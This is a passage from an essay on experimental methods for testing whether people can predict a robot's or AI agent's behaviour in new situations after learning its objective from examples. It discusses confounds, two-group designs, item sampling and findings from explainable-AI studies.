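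In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 326 people bet money on either a robot or a coin toss. The robot's task was to put a plastic bottle in the trash. The researchers combined each person's bet and confidence into a score from −5 (sure of the coin) to 5 (sure of the robot). The average score fell by 3.40 after a video in which the robot fumbled the bottle, but by only 0.67 after one in which it smoothly threw away a stapler instead. When it threw away a reusable thermos, 42 per cent of viewers thought it had succeeded.

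Throwing away the wrong object could suggest that the robot has the wrong aim, yet it hardly affected the bets. But the evidence that different kinds of failure affected the bets differently is weak (p = 0.068 after correction), and Violette and colleagues asked only whether the robot would succeed. Confidence recovered quickly, and after two more videos, both showing successes, 95 per cent of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5.

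These experiments measure beliefs about reliability or urns. Solomon and colleagues switched between agents with different objectives but didn't ask for predictions. An experimenter could do both by teaching everyone that the grass-and-rock robot has a penalty of 10 for rock, secretly lowering the penalty to 2 for half of them, and then asking them to predict the robot's path. The unchanged robot would occasionally cross a rock by mistake. People update too little if they still expect detours after the changed robot has crossed several rocks, and too much if they stop expecting detours after the unchanged robot's first mistake.

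## What a good test score has to rule out

The experiments so far have tested people in such different ways that their scores can't be compared. A person who got 80 per cent on one test may have learned less about the robot than someone who got 50 per cent on another. The table shows what people saw in the main studies, what was new in the test, and whether objective inference and case matching would have led to different answers.

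| Study | What people saw | What was new | Response | Score | Did the items separate inference from matching? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014: robot arm | 13 reaches for a bottle | obstacles, arm positions, bottle positions | pick one of three movements, or "none" | right or wrong, before and after | Partly, as some wrong options resembled an example |
| Huang and colleagues, 2017: car | a few drives | the traffic | pick one of four trajectories | confidence, plus or minus | Only for people who had seen one strategy of a pair |
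| Li and colleagues, 2017: park | one path | the map | draw the path | cost ratio | Not by design |
| Lage and colleagues, 2019: treatment | 12 treatment decisions | the patient's measurements | pick one of four actions | right or wrong | Yes, on at least three or four of nine |
| Lage and colleagues, 2019: grid | 24 moves | the starting tile | pick one of five actions | right or wrong | Yes, on at least five of nine |
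| Lee and colleagues, 2022: delivery and other robots | five to seven examples per robot | the map | give the full path | right or wrong | No, the items varied in the precision they required |
| Ibs and colleagues, 2024: planet | five routes | the layout of the tiles | steer the robot | suboptimal moves, likelihood | Yes, on the first move |
| Sanneman and colleagues, 2024: heat maps | a simplified map of the rewards | in one task, a separate grid | rank the features, plan a path | order of the features, regret | No, people saw no behaviour to match |
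| Solomon and colleagues, 2025: updated agent | two policies on one board | other boards, in the scoring only | choose the better policy | right on one board, or on average | No, people predicted no behaviour |

### How new the situation is

The smallest change is a new starting point in a familiar world, as in Lage and colleagues' grid. People can do well by remembering locations, because the destination hasn't moved. A new layout prevents this. In the park, planet and delivery studies, people had to connect rewards to how the tiles looked, though knowing which tiles the robot avoids was often enough.

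A trade-off that none of the examples showed is harder to predict. Suppose people have seen that the delivery robot will take two extra actions to avoid a mud tile, but not four, and will take two extra actions to recharge, but not four. They can tell that avoiding a mud tile and recharging are each worth between 2 and 4 extra actions. They can then work out that the robot won't cross two mud tiles to reach a charger, even though they have never seen it trade mud against recharging, because avoiding two tiles is worth more than 4 actions and recharging is worth less than 4. Someone who only remembers the detours has no similar case to copy. None of the studies in the table reports separate scores for items like this.

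Adding a new feature changes the situation even more. If the delivery robot comes to a patch of ice, a person can't predict what it will do from a belief about mud and recharging alone. They should answer "I don't know" unless they have formed some broader idea, such as that the robot avoids slippery ground. Taylor-Davies and colleagues' players met gems of unknown colours, but they only had to decide which agent to follow. The models behind the teaching studies also leave out new features. For example, Lee and colleagues assume that the learner knows everything about the robot's world except the weights.

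Other things besides the map can change between learning and use. Barnett and Ceci reviewed a century of research on human learning in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002). They argue that the debate over whether people transfer what they learn to very different settings had made little progress because researchers were comparing unlike studies. Their taxonomy has nine dimensions. Three concern the content: the skill learned, how the test measures performance, and how much people have to remember. Six concern the context: the subject area, place, time elapsed, purpose, social setting and form of the task. Given all these differences, they consider it misguided to estimate a single effect size for such transfer.

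The robot studies changed very little on most of these dimensions. Nearly all of them tested people within minutes of the examples. The main exception is Narayan's second test, which came a day or so later. In the treatment, grid and planet tasks, the examples stayed on the screen, so people didn't have to remember them. None of the studies tested whether people who had learned what a robot values in one job could predict it in another.

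The largest gap is between the screen and a physical robot. Dragan and Srinivasa used the real HERB, but they measured how close people stood to it, not whether people could predict its movements in new situations. A National Academies chapter on transfer lists ways training can differ from performance, including the responses available to people and how tired or stressed they are. All of these would change on a warehouse floor. A participant looking down on a grid sees every route at once and can take a minute to count tiles, while a worker sees the robot from one side and has to decide quickly whether to step back.

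### Rival explanations and their controls

Researchers who study explanations of machine-learning models also have to work out what a good score means. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed *forward simulation*, a test in which people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. But explanations often reveal the output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, note that three earlier studies had people make predictions about the same inputs that the explanations covered. Hase and Bansal instead tested people on different inputs from the ones explained, which is also the basic control against *remembering the examples* in a robot study. It helps to include a few of the old situations too, as Dragan and Srinivasa did, so that researchers can compare the scores to see how much memory contributes.

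A matcher can still answer questions about new situations, so keeping the items apart does not rule out *case matching*. Experimenters can control for it with diagnostic items, which they should choose using several definitions of similarity, because real matchers may not judge similarity the way a model does, as in Lage and colleagues' grid.

A person may also be *projecting their own preferences*. Someone who hates being late may expect the car to cut in because they would do so themselves. To check for this, an experimenter can ask people what they would do in each test situation, preferably on another day, and then look at the items where their own choice differs from the robot's. Suppose a person would take the robot's route on seven items out of ten. They would score 70 per cent by predicting their own route every time, without knowing anything about the robot, so only the other three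 items can show that they have learned something.

Even people without strong preferences expect a robot to do what any sensible agent would do, such as head for its target and avoid bumping into things, and this can raise their scores. Hase and Bansal faced this problem with one of their models, which judged whether film reviews were positive or negative and was right 81 per cent of the time. Someone who could read the reviews and assumed that the model was always right would have predicted its judgements with the same accuracy. So Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of reviews that the model had judged rightly and wrongly, which reduced the accuracy of this strategy to 50 per cent. In a robot study, half the items could be ones where the robot does something that most people wouldn't expect.

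Lage and colleagues ran simulations with Pac-Man but left it out of the human study, because they thought people would have too many expectations about it. They also chose test items on which the agent's actions were evenly spread, so that always answering "left" wouldn't earn a high score.

In a multiple-choice test, people can also succeed by eliminating wrong options. In the driving study, Huang and colleagues used only wrong trajectories that scored badly under the car's true objective. If some of these would score badly under any reasonable objective, participants could rule them out without knowing the car's objective. One control is to show the options to people who haven't seen any examples. Another is to make every wrong option the best trajectory under some other plausible objective, so that all four look like competent driving.

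### Teaching two groups different objectives

A single design can rule out several of these explanations at once. The experimenter randomly assigns people to two groups, uses examples to teach each group a different robot's objective, and tests both groups on the same items, on which the two robots behave differently. People's preferences, common sense, skill at eliminating options and anything else they bring with them should be the same in both groups. If the groups give different answers, the examples must have caused the difference.

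Suppose robot A has a penalty of 4 for each rock tile, robot B has a penalty of 10, and both have a penalty of 1 for grass. Everyone sees their robot go around one rock and cross another:

| | Goes round when the detour adds | Crosses when the detour adds | What this shows about the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 2 tiles (target on the right) | 4 tiles (target on the left) | between 3 and 5 |
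| Robot B | 8 tiles (target on the left) | 10 tiles (target on the right) | between 9 and 11 |

Both groups then get the same two test items, each with the target on the right. In item 1, a detour around one rock adds 6 tiles, so going round replaces one rock tile with seven grass tiles. Robot A crosses (4 against 7) and robot B goes round (10 against 7). In item 2, a detour around two rocks in a row adds 10 tiles, so going round replaces two rock tiles with twelve grass tiles. Again, robot A crosses (8 against 12) and robot B goes round (20 against 12).

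| How people answer | Right in group A | Right in group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the penalty | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Always expect a crossing | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 50% |
| Always expect a detour | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 50% |
| Copy the example with the target on the same side | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| Copy the example with the most similar detour | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 75% |

People who ignore the examples average 50 per cent correct across the two groups, whatever they expect. If a share q of them would predict a crossing regardless of which robot they saw, group A is right q of the time and group B is right 1 − q of the time, so the average is (q + 1 − q)/2 = 1/2. Suppose that 80 per cent of group A and 45 per cent of group B predict a crossing. An experimenter who tested only group A would report a score of 80 per cent. Testing both groups shows that group B is right only 55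 per cent of the time, that the average is 67.5 per cent, and that the examples shifted predictions by 35 percentage points.

The design alone doesn't exclude case matching, because the two groups have seen different behaviour to copy. In the example, the target's side misleads people who match by how the map looks. Someone who matches by the length of the detour does much better, failing only on item 2 in group B, where the robot goes around two rocks although it earlier crossed one to save the same distance. An experimenter would need several items like that one and would have to score them separately.

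None of the studies in the table used the full design. The park study had robots that preferred grass and robots that preferred rock, but the two groups walked through different parks. In two experiments, Dragan and Srinivasa taught people two ways a robot could move, then checked how often people who had watched the less natural movement still chose the more natural one. The materials for a fuller version already exist. For example, Solomon and colleagues trained six policies with different weights for the same kind of board.

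### When people learn the objective and still fail

A low score can also mislead, because the examples may leave the answer open, as they did for the robot whose penalty might have been 5 or 10. An experimenter can check this before recruiting anyone by giving the examples to an exact observer and recording how often its best guess is right. If the observer is certain on three of six items and has to guess between two equally likely answers on the other three, it will average 4.5 right answers, or 75 per cent. People who score 70 per cent on that test have learned nearly all they could from the examples.

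People may also know the weights but plan badly. Lee and colleagues choose their examples assuming that a learner who knows the weights can work out the best path, which is reasonable on a small map but less so on a large one. Testing a group that is told the weights shows how much planning errors lower scores. If people score 40 per cent with no examples, 60 per cent after the examples and 80 per cent when told the weights, the examples gave half the improvement that being told the weights gave: (60 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 0.5.

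*Transfer*, a review of research for biology teaching, reports that students often learn a concept but don't realize that it applies in a new context, or realize it and struggle to apply it. Similarly, a person who has learned that the delivery robot avoids mud might not think of this when the next map is ten times as large and full of shelves. To check for this, the experimenter could remind half the participants to consider the robot's objective. If the reminder raises their scores, they had the knowledge but weren't using it.

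A simpler possibility is that people forget the examples. Hase and Bansal didn't let participants look back at them during the test, and some found it hard to remember what they had noticed. Leaving the examples on the screen for half the group would show how much forgetting affects scores, but it would also make the test easier for people who answer by matching new cases to the examples.

### Test items are a sample too

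Researchers usually treat their participants as a sample of people and report how uncertain the average is. They rarely do the same for test items, although a claim about "new situations" covers situations nobody tested. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that, for complex tasks, no one can list every scenario in which a system might fail. Several studies in the table used only six or nine items per task.

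Suppose items vary in difficulty, so that the share of people who get an item right has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across items. With six randomly chosen items, the average score has a standard error of at least 20/√6, or about 8 points, even if a million people take the test. Reducing it to 2 points would take 100 items, but each participant could answer a different random six. When two groups answer the same items, much of this error cancels out, but one group's examples may still happen to suit those items.

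Hase and Bansal allowed for this with a *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. They resampled items as well as people. The resulting ranges are wide, typically about 9 or 10 points on either side of the estimate.

Most robot studies didn't draw their test items at random. Huang and colleagues selected driving situations in which the car could plausibly do many different things. Lage and colleagues left out grid tiles on which the agent had more than one best action. They also tried to choose items on which each of their two models would do about as well as it did on all the unseen tiles, but the chosen items exaggerate the difference between the models. With the goal-oriented examples, the inference model beat the matching model by 67 percentage points on all the unseen tiles and by 89 on the nine test items.

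Hand-picking test items is fine for finding out which strategy people use, because a random sample may contain few items that distinguish between strategies. But the resulting score doesn't measure how often people would be right in practice. In two thirds of the driving study's situations, the other car doesn't matter. If people were right 95 per cent of the time in those and 40 per cent of the time in the rest, they would be right 77 per cent of the time overall, but they would score only 40 per cent on a test made up of the harder situations. To answer both questions, an experimenter can sample at random within each kind of situation, report the scores separately, and weight them by how common each kind is to get an overall score.

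### Predicting a model and working with it

With these controls in place, Hase and Bansal found that most explanations helped people very little. They recruited 32 undergraduates, some of whom took the test twice, and tried five kinds of explanation for two models, the film-review model and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, people studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions.

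LIME, which shows which features pushed the output up or down, was the only explanation that clearly improved predictions for either model. It raised accuracy on the income model by 11 points from an average of 71 per cent (p = 0.014). But with ten independent comparisons, there would be about a 13 per cent chance of at least one result this strong even if no explanation worked. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, which goes a little too far. Some of it could come from seeing the examples a second time, since no group saw them again without explanations.

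They also ran a counterfactual test, in which people saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output for an edited version of that input. The explanation that helped was a *prototype*, a known case that the model treats as similar. It raised accuracy by about 10 points (p = 0.032). In the forward test, accuracy with prototypes fell by about 3 points, well within chance. Seeing a similar case may help people predict the effect of small changes to an input they can see, but do little to help them with new inputs. That would fit case matching, though the uncertainty ranges around the two estimates overlap.

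People who can predict a system in a test may not use that knowledge when they have a different task. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and used a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content was above some level. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. In another, 102 people made the decision themselves, most of them with the AI's advice and an explanation. The explanation was either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognized.

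People predicted the AI correctly 64 per cent of the time with either explanation. When they made their own decisions and the AI was wrong, they got 63 per cent right with the similar meals and 48 per cent with the ingredients (p = 0.01). So the prediction test did not detect a difference that affected people's decisions. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction test forces people to think about the AI, while people with a decision to make may not bother. Their prediction task didn't test transfer, because people saw an explanation for the meal they were asked about, but the warning still applies to robots. A warehouse worker who can draw a robot's route in a quiz may still step into its path while looking for a parcel, and an experimenter would notice this only by giving people their own work to do.

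Recent studies of people and artificial agents often measure other kinds of understanding. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), people predicted a robot's plan in 12 scenarios after it described parts of the plan, but the robot had a new random goal each time, so there was no lasting objective to learn. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) had a proper control group, with 37 people who received explanations and 33 who didn't, but it tested whether they could identify what had caused an agent's mistake in behaviour they had already seen.

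In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), people read a specification, such as that a rescue robot should avoid danger zones during deliveries, and then judged whether an agent's behaviour fitted it. Someone can do this well and still be unable to work out the specification from the behaviour. The first user study in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested whether laypeople understood a tool for asking questions about a driving agent, not whether they understood the agent.

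### Robots without a compact objective

All the tests of transfer so far rely on the assumption, stated explicitly by Huang and colleagues, that a robot's behaviour follows directly from the objective it maximizes. This holds for a robot that plans its route by comparing scores, but less well for one that learns by trial and error, because its learned behaviour may not maximize its reward function. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people watched videos of agents that were still learning. An agent's objective can stay the same throughout such a video while its behaviour changes, so an observer who treats every early mistake as a preference will infer the wrong objective.

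A robot that runs on a large neural network trained to imitate people may have no reward function. If it also takes instructions in ordinary language, its goal can change with each instruction. There may be no short list of weights for people to learn, in which case it makes no sense to ask whether they have learned the right one.

People could still learn something that carries over, such as that the robot gives way to pedestrians or handles glass slowly whatever its task. To measure how well a short description can predict the robot, researchers could fit a weighted sum of features to its behaviour in some situations and test it in others. If the best weights predict 70 per cent of the robot's choices in the new situations, a person who scores 68 per cent has done about as well as anyone could with such a description. Someone who scores 80 per cent must know something that the weights leave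 out. They might well be matching the new situations to ones they have already seen, which could be the better strategy for predicting a robot that itself learned from examples.

The robot may also act differently when the same situation comes up twice. If it gives way in 70 per cent of runs, nobody can predict more than 70 per cent of runs correctly on average, so it is better to ask for probabilities. An experimenter can score these by the squared difference from what happened, counting 1 if the robot gives way and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A person who says 70 per cent averages 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and a person who says 100 per cent averages 0.30.

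The two-group design works for these robots too, because it doesn't require anyone to write down an objective. Researchers could train one network on demonstrations from cautious drivers and another on demonstrations from hurried drivers, show each group one of the resulting cars, and get the correct answers by running both cars through the test situations. To rule out matching, they would still need diagnostic items, which are situations that look like an example but in which the car behaves differently. They would have to search for these, because they wouldn't have the weights of a written objective to calculate them from.
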